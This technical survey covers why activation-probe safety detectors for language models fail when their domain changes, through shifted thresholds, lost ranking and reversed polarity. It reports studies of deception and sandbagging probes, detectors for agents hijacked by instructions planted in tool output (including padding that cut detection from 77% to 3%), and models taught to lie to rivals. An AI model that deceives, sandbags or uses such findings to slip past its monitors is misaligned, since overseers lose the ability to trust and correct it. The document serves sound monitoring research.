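# Reversed scores, shifted thresholds and recalibration costs when safety detectors change domain

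## What a safety detector fixes when it is built

A safety detector for a language model scores a user's prompt, a reply or one step of a longer task for signs of harm, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a set threshold. Many recent detectors are *probes*, which are small classifiers, usually linear, that take the model's internal activations as input. These activations are lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train a probe on one collection of labelled examples, the *source domain*, and then run it on a different *target domain*, which may be another task, other users, a newer release of the model, or the same model after further training.

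A probe moved to a new domain can fail in three ways, each of which can happen without the others. Its scores may all shift up or down, so that the alarm threshold no longer gives the false alarm rate its owner chose. The scores may stop separating harmful cases from harmless ones. Or they may reverse, so that harmful cases score lower than harmless ones. A deployer who notices only that attacks are getting through cannot tell which failure has happened, and the fix for one can make another worse.

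### Why deployers use probes

The main reason to use a probe is cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking every conversation with a second language model can double the bill if that model is about as capable as the first. A probe adds very little because it uses activations that the monitored model has already computed. The paper's best probes performed about as well as Gemini models prompted for the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed the probes that Google runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a saving of six orders of magnitude for probes that flag high-stakes conversations. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues,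 2026), scoring every token that a large model processed reduced its output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users and required one extra graphics processor.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) probed activations because a model's output may look innocent while the reasoning behind it is not.

### From activations to an alarm

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of activations into the next. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, describe a typical way to build a monitor on one of those layers. They take 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and run each through the model. The layer produces one vector per token, and they average these over the prompt to get a single vector h. Then they standardise: from each coordinate of h they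 subtract that coordinate's mean over the training prompts and divide by its standard deviation, which gives z. Logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a linear classifier to yes-or-no labels, finds a weight vector w and a constant b, and the score of a prompt is

s = w·z + b.

To choose the layer, they fit probes at every second layer and keep the one whose probes best rank held-out prompts. Last, they set the threshold T by scoring at least 1,000 further prompts known to be harmless, a *benign reference set*, and taking the lowest score that no more than 1% of them reach. With 1,000 prompts, that is roughly the tenth-highest score. Any prompt with s ≥ T then raises an alarm.

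Other builders vary these steps. McKenzie and colleagues compare averaging over tokens with taking the maximum, using only the last token, and several weighted averages. Alfano and colleagues replace the average with a small recurrent network that carries a running memory from token to token, so their probe is not linear overall, though its last step is still a weighted sum plus a constant. Kramár and colleagues pick the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, rather than aiming for a fixed false alarm rate. In that sum, false alarms on ordinary traffic weigh ten times as much as missed attacks.

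Whatever the recipe, the builders have settled four things on source data by the time the probe goes into service.

Building a linear probe first fixes its *direction*, the vector w. The probe discards everything about an activation except its position along this line. Training also fixes the probe's *polarity*, meaning which end of the line stands for harm. The vectors w and −w mark the same line, so only the training labels determine whether high or low scores indicate harm.

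The *threshold* depends on which harmless prompts the builders had available, so a "1% false alarm rate" is 1% of that particular pool. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a second public collection that was put through the same filters.

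The last part to be fixed is the *map from score to probability*. This is usually the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which converts any score to a number between 0 and 1. An alarm with a fixed threshold does not need this map, but anyone who wants to read 0.8 as "harmful four times out of five" does, and such readings are often inaccurate. McKenzie and colleagues pass their probe's uncertain cases to a larger model. They did not trust the probabilities enough to select cases near 0.5, so they select those near the median score.

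A *frozen* probe is applied to the target domain with all of this unchanged, including the layer and the standardisation statistics. *Recalibration* changes the threshold or the probability map but keeps w. *Refitting* learns a new w from labelled target examples.

### Alarm rates and ranking

The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, and the *true positive rate* is the share of harmful cases that do. The *operating point* is the pair of rates at the threshold in use, which are the rates that users and attackers experience.

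Researchers more often report a different number, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a harmful case and S⁻ that of a harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect ranking, 0.5 is a coin toss, and anything under 0.5 means that harmful cases tend to score lower: a *reversal*, or polarity flip.

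T does not appear in that formula, so AUROC cannot reveal a threshold shift. Adding the same constant to every score, multiplying every score by the same positive factor, or applying any other strictly increasing transformation leaves every comparison between a harmful and a harmless case unchanged. But the false positive rate is Pr(S⁻ ≥ T), which becomes Pr(S⁻ ≥ T − c) if every score rises by c.

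Such a rise can happen easily. If a change to the model adds the same vector δ to every prompt's activations, each coordinate of z moves by δᵢ/dᵢ, where dᵢ is the stored standard deviation, and every score moves by the sum of wᵢδᵢ/dᵢ over the coordinates. Because this sum is the same for every prompt, the ranking stays the same, but the alarm rate can take any value.

The probability map can also fail unnoticed. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) studies probes that predict whether a model will solve a problem. A probe trained only on English ranked problems almost as well as one trained on several languages (AUROC 0.729 against 0.741), but its average gap between predicted and observed success rates was about three times as large (0.125 against 0.043). *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests ranking,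 probability calibration and threshold transfer separately because each can fail while the others remain useful.

Even before a detector changes domain, its AUROC is only a rough guide to how well it performs at a chosen threshold. The deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 and caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues chose had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but the best detection rate they report at a 1% false positive rate is 43%. Gao reports a monitor for AI agents that had received malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. It reached an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at a threshold locked for 5% false alarms.

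Thirty-eight is a small number, below the 40 Gao had required in advance, and part of the gap probably comes from how Gao counts false alarms. Gao counts them per task, and each task consists of ten attempts, any one of which can set off the alarm. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance for the whole task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Keeping the rate per task to 5% therefore requires a much higher threshold than keeping the rate per attempt to 5%.

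### The three failures in numbers

Suppose that harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and harmful scores follow N(2,1). This is the equal-variance model that *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* sets out. With Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution below x, the false positive rate at threshold T is 1 − Φ(T) and the true positive rate is 1 − Φ(T − 2). The AUROC has a closed formula too, which *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives as

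AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/√(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

with μ₁ and σ₁ the mean and standard deviation of the harmful scores and μ₀ and σ₀ those of the harmless ones.

A false positive rate of 1% requires T = 2.33. The true positive rate is then 1 − Φ(0.33), about 37%, and the AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92. So a detector with a respectable AUROC misses nearly two thirds of the positives even before the scores shift. In the table, T stays at 2.33 and the scores shift.

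| Change | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | AUROC | False positive rate | True positive rate | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source domain) | N(0,1) | N(2,1) | 0.92 | 1% | 37% | None |
| Every score rises by 1 | N(1,1) | N(3,1) | 0.92 | 9% | 75% | New threshold |
| Harmful scores fall to a mean of 0.2 | N(0,1) | N(0.2,1) | 0.56 | 1% | 2% | New direction |
| Harmful scores fall to a mean of −2 | N(0,1) | N(−2,1) | 0.08 | 1% | Under 0.001% | Sign change and new threshold |

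When every score rises by 1, false alarms increase ninefold. Detection also doubles, so the change would look like an improvement in a test on attacks alone. Raising T to 3.33 restores both original rates, and the deployer can find that threshold using only harmless prompts from the target domain. If every score instead falls by 1, the false positive rate drops to 0.04% and detection to 9%, a failure that is harder to notice and more dangerous. Shire and Kim say that a guardrail *fails closed* when its false positive rate at least doubles and *fails open* when that rate drops to half or less. The largest rise in false positive rate they measured after a public model release was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

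When the harmful scores have a mean of 0.2, moving the threshold achieves almost nothing. To catch 37% of harmful cases again, the deployer would have to lower T to 0.53, which would also flag about 30% of harmless cases. This problem is called *ranking loss*, and fixing it requires fitting a new direction to labelled target examples. This works only if another direction in the activations still separates the two classes.

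An AUROC of 0.08 is as far from chance as 0.92, so the score holds as much information as before, but in reverse. Lowering the threshold to catch the missed attacks makes things worse, because catching half of the harmful cases would require T = −2, where 98% of harmless cases raise an alarm. Multiplying every score by −1 returns the harmful cases to a mean of 2 and the AUROC to 0.92. The threshold also needs to be reset, because the top of the flipped scale is the bottom of the old one, and nobody calibrated that end. In this example the harmless scores are symmetric around zero, so the new threshold is again 2.33. If their mean had been 1 before the flip, the new threshold would be 1.33.

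The false positive column still shows exactly 1% under ranking loss and under reversal, so a deployer who watches only the false alarm rate would miss both problems. Watching only AUROC would miss the threshold shift. The false positive rate is also easier to check, because harmless prompts are plentiful, while computing AUROC for the target domain requires labelled harmful cases from it.

The quality of a detector's ranking limits how much a new threshold can help. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a video model has seen enough of a clip to answer a question. On target data where "ready" moments were much rarer, accuracy with the old threshold was on average 23 percentage points lower than with the best possible one. Direction, layer and scaling were held fixed, so the threshold was responsible for this loss. But the AUROC on those data was only 0.65 to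 0.76, and even the best possible threshold beat a constant answer of "not ready" by less than three percentage points.

### Why models and traffic change

The deployer often controls neither the model nor the traffic. Shire and Kim assume a deployer whose supplier replaces the model on its own schedule and does not disclose what the new version was trained on. Traffic changes with the users. The changes Kramár and colleagues list are much longer prompts, conversations that turn malicious only after several exchanges, and attackers who rewrite their requests to get past the monitor. Training on every kind of traffic in advance is not always practical. When they included prompts of up to a million tokens, training cost 22 times as much.

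Statisticians classify such changes by which part of the data differs. Here, x is the input and y is its label. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) distinguish three kinds in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*.

- *Covariate shift*: the mix of inputs P(x) changes, but the chance of a label given an input, P(y|x), does not. A company opens its chatbot to security engineers, say, and harmless questions about malware become common.
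- *Label shift*, which they call prior probability shift: only the class shares P(y) change, and each class looks as it did before.
- *Concept shift*: the relation between input and label itself changes. In their example the inputs stay where they were, but the positive class, which used to lie to the right of zero, now lies between −2 and 2.

They tie covariate shift to problems in which the input determines the label, and label shift to those in which the label determines the input. Safety detection fits both descriptions. A malicious purpose leads someone to write a malicious prompt, and a written policy, applied to the text, determines whether the prompt counts as harmful.

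Label shift is the mildest of these for an alarm. Both rates are shares within a class and the AUROC compares the classes, so none of them changes when the class sizes change. The correct probability map does change. In the worked example, the correct log-odds of harm at score s are 2s − 2 + ln(π/(1 − π)), where π is the share of harmful cases. At s = 2.33, the chance of harm is 93% if half of all cases are harmful, as in a typical training set, and 13% if one in a hundred is.

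The vocabulary is less helpful for the other failures. If the score is treated as the input and the label as its cause, all three changes in the table are concept shift, because the class shares stay fixed while the scores within a class move, but their repairs have little in common. A model update fits the vocabulary even less well. The prompts and their labels stay the same, so there is no shift in the text, yet every activation the probe receives may be different.

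## Where detector scores have been found to rank backwards

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built deception probes that generally still ranked deceptive responses above honest ones in new domains. They trained the probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, using two datasets. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other contains replies to simple roleplaying scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as the model hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations (*sandbagging*). Every AUROC in those tests was at least 0.96, yet the team judged the probes too weak to be a robust defence.

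On much smaller models, probes trained on the roleplaying data ranked sandbagging backwards.

### Deception probes on models of 1 to 9 billion parameters

In August 2026 a researcher ran three of the released datasets through five open models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The roleplaying set has 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues, the insider-trading set 80 and 91, and the sandbagging set 512 and 420. The 70B model had written all the replies, which the smaller models only processed. For each model and dataset, the researcher averaged activations over all the reply's tokens, at a layer 27.5% of the way through the model (the same relative depth as in the 70B work), and fitted a logistic regression probe.

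On held-out dialogues from a probe's own dataset, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Each of the five models allows six transfers from one dataset to another, and the mean AUROC across all 30 was 0.468. Probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging scored far below 0.5, the level expected from a probe with no signal: 0.157 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.186 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.205 on Llama-3.2-1B, 0.221 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.273 on Gemma-2-9B. The other 25 transfers averaged 0.52.

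The standard errors were between 0.012 and 0.016, so even the highest of the five AUROCs is about 14 standard errors below chance. Multiplying the scores by −1 would give AUROCs of roughly 0.73 to 0.84. However, a deployer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know that the sign should be changed, and the same change would reverse the ranking in any transfer where the scores still pointed the right way.

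Kumar (2026) also found cross-dataset AUROCs as low as 0.147 for deception probes, and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) measured a mean off-domain AUC of 0.376 after reinforcement learning. Kirch and colleagues tested probes for eight behaviours and found that performance fell most for deception when the domain changed.

### How much depends on which tokens are averaged

The roleplaying replies are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging replies are multiple-choice answers in a fixed layout with markup tags. A probe that averages over the whole reply might therefore respond to layout. In September 2026 the same researcher tested this by varying the *pooling rule*, the method for combining a reply's token vectors into one.

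The researcher explored the question on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, then fixed the protocol before running it on Llama-3.2-3B. One probe was trained on roleplaying replies averaged over all their tokens, and another on the same replies averaged over only the last four. Both probes scored 912 sandbagging replies twice, once as written and once after a template replaced each reply with a short sentence stating the same chosen answer.

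| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original reply | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The researcher later found that the code had wrongly split some training replies, making the second part look like a new message. Correcting this lowered the difference only slightly, to 0.395.

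The reversal on the original replies depends on the pooling rule. It disappears when only the last four tokens are used, although an AUROC of 0.577 is of little use. The experiment is much weaker evidence that layout causes the reversal. Stripping the markup tags alone did not meaningfully help in the exploratory runs. The template removes the written reasoning on which the labels were based as well as the layout, and both probes still rank honest replies higher under it. On Gemma-2-9B, the template barely changed the whole-reply result. Each pooling rule also had its own probe, so the comparison changes both the learned direction and the averaging.

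Question source is also a confound in the sandbagging data. The questions come from different sources, including MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge useful for building weapons. A score based only on a question's source separates deceptive from honest replies with an AUC of 0.946. A probe that responded only to subject matter could therefore rank the replies mostly correctly or mostly backwards without detecting deception. The template's opposite effects did appear within each source, but that check is weak because it includes only 21 deceptive MMLU replies and 29 honest WMDP replies.

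Choices other than pooling also matter. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) ran the same transfer, from roleplaying to sandbagging, on Llama-3.1-8B and got an AUROC of 0.606, against 0.157 in the August test. Both tests averaged over the whole reply, but Yoo and Skapars standardised the inputs and read layer 15 of 32 instead of roughly layer 9. Nobody has varied the layer and the scaling separately, so either could explain the gap, as could some smaller difference in how the data was prepared.

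A second result from Yoo and Skapars comes closer to a reversal. They split the roleplaying activations into principal components, the directions along which those activations vary most, and trained probes on small subsets of them. When they chose the components that a sandbagging-trained probe weighted most heavily, but learned the weights from roleplaying, transfer to sandbagging fell below chance. When they chose components by trial and error against sandbagging labels, again learning the weights from roleplaying, the AUROC reached 0.832. The model, layer and pooling rule were the same in both cases, so the choice of components alone determined whether the ranking was backwards or fairly good.

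None of this retests the 70B result. The original probe cannot run on the small models because their activation vectors have a different length. The September test averaged over reasoning passages that the original scoring had left out. The 70B model was also processing its own replies, while the small models were processing another model's. The gap could therefore come from model size, from which model wrote the replies, or from which tokens were scored.

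### Single measures that change sign

Some detectors compute one statistic and treat high (or low) values as suspicious. Their reversals are easier to interpret because no learned weights are involved.

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) report the most extreme values in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* They fed Llama-3.1-8B templated answers to arithmetic, history and counting questions, each flawed in one specific way, and computed three statistics that others had proposed or that seemed natural for detecting hallucinations. Let H be the matrix whose m rows are the activations of the m tokens at one layer, and let λ₁, …, λₘ be the eigenvalues of HHᵀ.

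- The *hidden score* is the average of log λᵢ, a measure of how much volume the token vectors span.
- The *matrix entropy* is −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, where qᵢ is λᵢ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. It measures how evenly the vectors spread over different directions.
- The *attention score* averages the logarithm of the weight each token gives to itself in the model's attention layers.

High values are supposed to indicate hallucination. For the severest version of two kinds of error, the AUROCs across the three subjects were these:

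| Statistic | Incoherent answers | Incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.00 in all three | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Attention score | 0.00 to 0.13 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.99 in all three | 0.00 to 0.50 |

Yeats and colleagues report the best of the model's 32 layers for each entry, so no other layer would have rescued the polarity.

The formulas probably explain the reversal. The team made answers incoherent by repeating them several times with different numbers. Repetition makes the token vectors nearly linearly dependent, which drives some eigenvalues towards zero and lowers the hidden score. Matrix entropy cannot exceed log m, so longer, repetitive answers can reach higher scores than answers cut short. If that is right, these statistics respond partly to length and repetition, and the type of error determines whether they move in the correct direction. Catching both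 kinds of error would require two statistics, or one with alarm thresholds at both ends.

Detectors of machine-written text often score how probable a passage is under a language model, and these scores can also rank backwards. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li et al., 2025) compares ordinary machine text with text from models trained to imitate authors such as Jane Austen and Mark Twain. Average log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.931 on ordinary text from one commercial model, but 0.092 on literary imitations by Qwen3-4B. Fast-DetectGPT, a stronger method that uses the same kind of signal, fell from 0.988 to 0.087. Entropy rose from 0.318 to 0.762, which is also a reversal because anyone who had calibrated on ordinary text would have treated low entropy as a sign of machine text.

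Fast-DetectGPT ranks backwards in some tests but not others. It scored 0.332 on literary imitations by Llama-3.1-8B and 0.995 on blog posts that Qwen2.5-72B wrote in other people's styles. These tests differ in both the generator and the kind of text, so style alone may not explain the gap.

*When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) reports that the entropy of a vision-language model's answer tokens predicted false positives better than chance on one benchmark and worse than chance on another. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a false positive means it says "yes" when the truth is "no". The AUROC was 0.726 on HallusionBench, which has visual illusions, edited images and charts, but 0.392 on POPE, which asks whether an object appears in a photograph.

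Singal attributes the low value to the model being more confident when it says "yes" than when it says "no", whether or not it is right. Every false positive is a "yes", so false positives tend to have high confidence. Among "yes" answers alone, the AUROC on POPE was 0.492, close to chance, so the apparent reversal came from comparing "yes" answers with "no" answers. The length of the written reasoning ranked answers in the same direction on both benchmarks (0.573 and 0.650).

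*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) studies AI agents that start obeying instructions an attacker has planted in a tool's output. The relationship between output length and attack reverses between two benchmarks. In AgentDrift, which is synthetic, attacked runs have shorter tool outputs, and average output length carries the largest weight in the paper's behavioural detector. In AgentDojo, which records runs of real agents, compromised runs have slightly longer outputs, and average length alone ranks them above benign runs with an AUROC of 0.558. Attackers can also manipulate this cue, because they write part of the output. Adding 1,200 characters to each planted text in AgentDrift cut one detector's true positive rate from 77% to 3%.

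A detector's overall AUROC can also hide a low score on one part of a benchmark. ReDeEP uses attention and other internal signals to detect hallucinations in answers based on supplied documents. It reaches an AUROC of 0.732 for LLaMA-2-7B on RAGTruth, a benchmark with three subtasks. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) splits this result by subtask and reports 0.395 on writing text from structured data. About 86% of the replies in that subtask contain a hallucination, against roughly half in the others. Guessing "hallucinated" for every reply in that subtask, and for no other, gives an overall AUROC of 0.712. A detector can therefore do well on the whole benchmark by recognising the subtask, even if it ranks the replies within it badly. The same subtask gave 0.668 for the 13B version and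 0.508 for Llama-3-8B.

Dubanowska and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People often hope that these features have a more stable meaning than raw activations. When classifiers trained on these features with RAGTruth were tested on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, their scores fell to between 0.48 and 0.53, which is about chance, with no sign of reversal.

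### Ordinary ranking loss

In most poor transfers, the AUROC falls toward 0.5 but not below it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B on the contrasting-instructions data and tested them on two other datasets. Llama-3.1-8B was one of the models that had shown a reversal in August. With the two test sets pooled, the AUROCs ranged from 0.571 to 0.722, and every 95% interval was above 0.5.

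Most of the loss came from the roleplaying set. In the easier set, AI Liar, the honest and deceptive replies are identical word for word and only the instructions differ, as in the training data. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on it. In the roleplaying set the replies themselves differ, and the best probe scored 0.706. A comparable probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored 0.964 on roleplaying with the 70B model. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that scale explains the difference, but they tested only one model size.

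A detector whose ranking is weakened but not reversed is still close to useless as an alarm. At a 1% false positive rate, the five probes detected between 1.8% and 7.5% of the pooled deceptive cases.

This also happens with larger models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural-network probes on four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, using replies in which the system prompt had told the model to lie. With the most data and the deepest access, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on that type of lie and 0.67 on types they had not been trained on. They did worst when a model, under pressure from a potentially harmful request, picked a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. The AUROC there was 0.49 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.47 for Mistral 24B.

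More training data often made transfer slightly worse. Transfer held steady up to about 560 training replies and then declined, while performance on the original type of lie kept improving. The authors suggest that the extra data makes the probe rely more on features of that type. Using a 70B model therefore does not guarantee transfer, although the failure measured at this scale was that the probe lost its ability to rank replies, not that it ranked them backwards.

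Abbasi and colleagues trained five kinds of hijacked-agent detector on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. All the AUROCs fell between 0.473 and 0.520, with intervals that include 0.5. Some of these detectors use output length, which has the wrong sign on AgentDojo, but one reversed feature does not have to reverse the total score.

### Telling a reversal from noise

Because a reversal calls for a change of sign and ranking loss for a new direction, mistaking one for the other is expensive. Chance alone can produce AUROCs well below 0.5 when either class is small. If a score has nothing to do with the label, and the cases are independent and untied, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with standard deviation

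√((n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12·n₁·n₀)),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless cases. About 95% of such useless scores land within 1.96 standard deviations of 0.5. The table applies this to several of the results above. For ReDeEP, the class counts are those that the published precision and recall imply.

| Result | Harmful / harmless cases | AUROC | Range expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
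| Roleplaying probe on sandbagging, mildest of five models | 420 / 512 | 0.273 | 0.46–0.54 |
| Answer entropy on POPE | 34 / 745 | 0.392 | 0.40–0.60 |
| ReDeEP on data-to-text, LLaMA-2-7B | 123 / 27 | 0.395 | 0.38–0.62 |
| Combined agent detector on AgentDojo | 2,294 / 392 | 0.473 | 0.47–0.53 |

Only the sandbagging result is far outside its range. The POPE value is borderline, and the ReDeEP value is consistent with chance. With 30 transfers, one or two should fall outside their ranges by chance, so a single mild reversal picked from a large grid is weak evidence. Results in the same direction across five models are stronger evidence, but they are not independent because the models share the same texts and labels.

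The formula also understates uncertainty when cases resemble one another. AgentDojo contains many runs of the same user task, so Abbasi and colleagues resample whole groups of runs to compute intervals. The interval for their combined detector is 0.427 to 0.512, which includes chance performance.

Intervals of this kind usually treat the probe as fixed, so they leave out the variation that comes from retraining it. In the August experiment, an early test with a single split of the roleplaying data gave AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed, probably because only about 17 honest dialogues were left for validation. The researcher switched to five-fold cross-validation for that check, but the transfer intervals still don't account for retraining. Goyal and colleagues are more thorough and run every setting 64 times, once for each combination of eight data draws and eight random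 starts of the probe.

Pooling datasets can create a reversal that none of them shows separately. Among "yes" answers, Singal found that answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.492 on POPE and 0.662 on HallusionBench, but 0.432 on the two combined, with an interval of 0.386 to 0.478, entirely below chance. AUROC averages over all pairs of a positive and a negative case, and pooling adds pairs whose members come from different benchmarks. These mixed pairs must lower the average, since neither benchmark alone has an AUROC that low. A narrow interval does not rule out this error, so each target dataset needs its own AUROC.

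The negative class also needs to be chosen carefully, because the choice could create or remove an apparent reversal. When Abbasi and colleagues added 4,987 failed attacks to the benign runs in that class, the AUROC of their combined detector rose from 0.473 to 0.626 with no change to the detector, because it scored failed attacks even lower than benign runs.

A full transfer matrix, in which every dataset serves as both source and target, helps locate the problem. Low values whenever a particular dataset is the target suggest a problem specific to that dataset, such as labels that follow topic or mean something different from the source labels. A low value for just one pair suggests a mismatch between those two datasets. The diagonal, where source and target are the same, shows whether the chosen activations separate the classes at all. Abbasi and colleagues made this last check a written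 rule. They call a near-chance result a transfer failure only if the same kind of detector does well when trained and tested within the target benchmark. A text-based detector met this condition with a score of 0.996 within AgentDojo. A detector with ten behavioural features scored 0.741 and did not meet it, so they classed it as a weak representation. They completed the rule after seeing the transfer results, which makes it a weaker safeguard against hindsight.

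A report of a reversal also has to state the layer, the input scaling and the pooling rule, since the sandbagging AUROC rises from 0.221 to 0.577 when the tokens are averaged. Analysts have to fix the polarity on the source data before they look at the target data, because choosing whichever sign works better on the test set always gives an AUROC of at least 0.5, which hides any reversal.

*Steering*, which means adding a probe's direction to the model's activations and observing the effect, does not reliably show which sign of the direction corresponds to deception. One of Bajwa and Poesio's probes usually ranked deceptive examples above honest ones on AI Liar, with an AUROC of 0.974. Yet adding its direction made the model slightly less likely to classify a transcript as deceptive, and subtracting it made the model slightly more likely to do so.

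## Why a detector's polarity reverses

Whether a linear probe ranks the right way round depends on the angle between its weight vector and the gap between the two classes. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the mean activations of harmless and harmful cases in the target domain, and let δ = μ₁ − μ₀. (Earlier, δ stood for a shift that moved every prompt alike. Here it is the gap between the classes.) Let Σ₀ and Σ₁ be the covariance matrices, which record how the activation coordinates vary together within each class. The mean scores of the two classes then differ by w·δ, and their variances are wᵀΣ₀w and wᵀΣ₁w, so the AUROC formula for normally distributed scores becomes

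AUROC = Φ(w·δ / √(wᵀ(Σ₀ + Σ₁)w)).

The denominator is always positive, so the polarity is the sign of w·δ. Noisier activations move the AUROC towards 0.5 but cannot move it past that point. A frozen probe reverses only if δ, the gap between harmful and harmless cases, changes direction enough to make w·δ negative.

A detector's polarity can reverse even when the model represents harm exactly as before. Suppose the activations contain two independent features, each with variance 1 within a class. One tracks harm, and its mean is 1 higher in harmful cases. The other tracks format, such as whether the text is a list, and its mean happens to be 2 higher in harmful cases in the training data. The best linear classifier weights each feature by the difference between its class means, so w = (1, 2). In the table, only the format difference changes.

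| Format difference | w·δ | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of the harm feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (source domain) | 5 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

The probe does no better than chance once the format difference has reversed and reached only a quarter of its original size. A probe that used harm alone would have kept its AUROC of 0.76 throughout, but ordinary training is not designed to select it, because using format as well raises the AUROC on the source data to 0.94. The probe that uses both would also score higher on held-out source data.

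Changing the sign of the probe in the last row gives an AUROC of 0.83. But with the flipped weights, (−1, −2), the harm feature counts as evidence of harmlessness, and the detector ranks well only because of format. Refitting on labelled target data gives (1, −2) and restores the AUROC to 0.94, but that probe would fail if the format difference changed back.

Marks and Tegmark described the same two-feature explanation in 2023 for probes that separate true statements from false ones. The explanation does not specify what the second feature is in a real detector. Experiments suggest three candidates: a label that coincided with the intended one during training, the presence of a negation, and the point at which the probe reads the model.

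### Labels that coincide in training

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which two labels agree on every training example and disagree on every test example. A system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with a single letter, and the letters that stand for 0 and 1 change from trial to trial.

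Every trial has a true bit and a *prescribed answer*, the value that the rules require the model to report. If the true bit is 1, the prescribed answer is 1 for an ally and 0 for a rival. A logistic regression probe predicts the true bit from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model replies. The two classes are "bit is 1" and "bit is 0" rather than harmful and harmless, so an AUROC under 0.5 means that trials with a 0 tend to score higher than trials with a 1.

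Suppose a developer has only examples of honest behaviour and trains the probe on ally trials alone. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal on those trials, so training a probe to predict either one uses the same data and produces the same w and the same scores. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. The training data doesn't determine whether the result is a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe.

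On rival trials, each label is the opposite of the other. Swapping the 0s and 1s turns every correctly ordered pair into an incorrectly ordered one, so for any score at all

AUROC against truth + AUROC against prescribed answer = 1.

This identity follows from the labels alone. Jayabahu's 751 measurements satisfy it to within rounding error, which only confirms that the code works. But the identity changes how to read a very low AUROC, because a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 is also a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.994.

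Jayabahu measured that 0.006 at the final layer of Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three training runs, after reinforcement learning had taught the model to lie to rivals on every evaluated trial. A linear probe trained on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as its label, scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations. The bit was therefore still linearly decodable, and the 0.006 does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

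This mixed fitting produced a different direction, not just the old one with its sign flipped. A flipped ally-trained probe would rank rival trials correctly but ally trials backwards. In four of the reward-trained models, the cosine between the ally-trained and mixed-trained directions at the final layer was between 0.53 and 0.59, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one.

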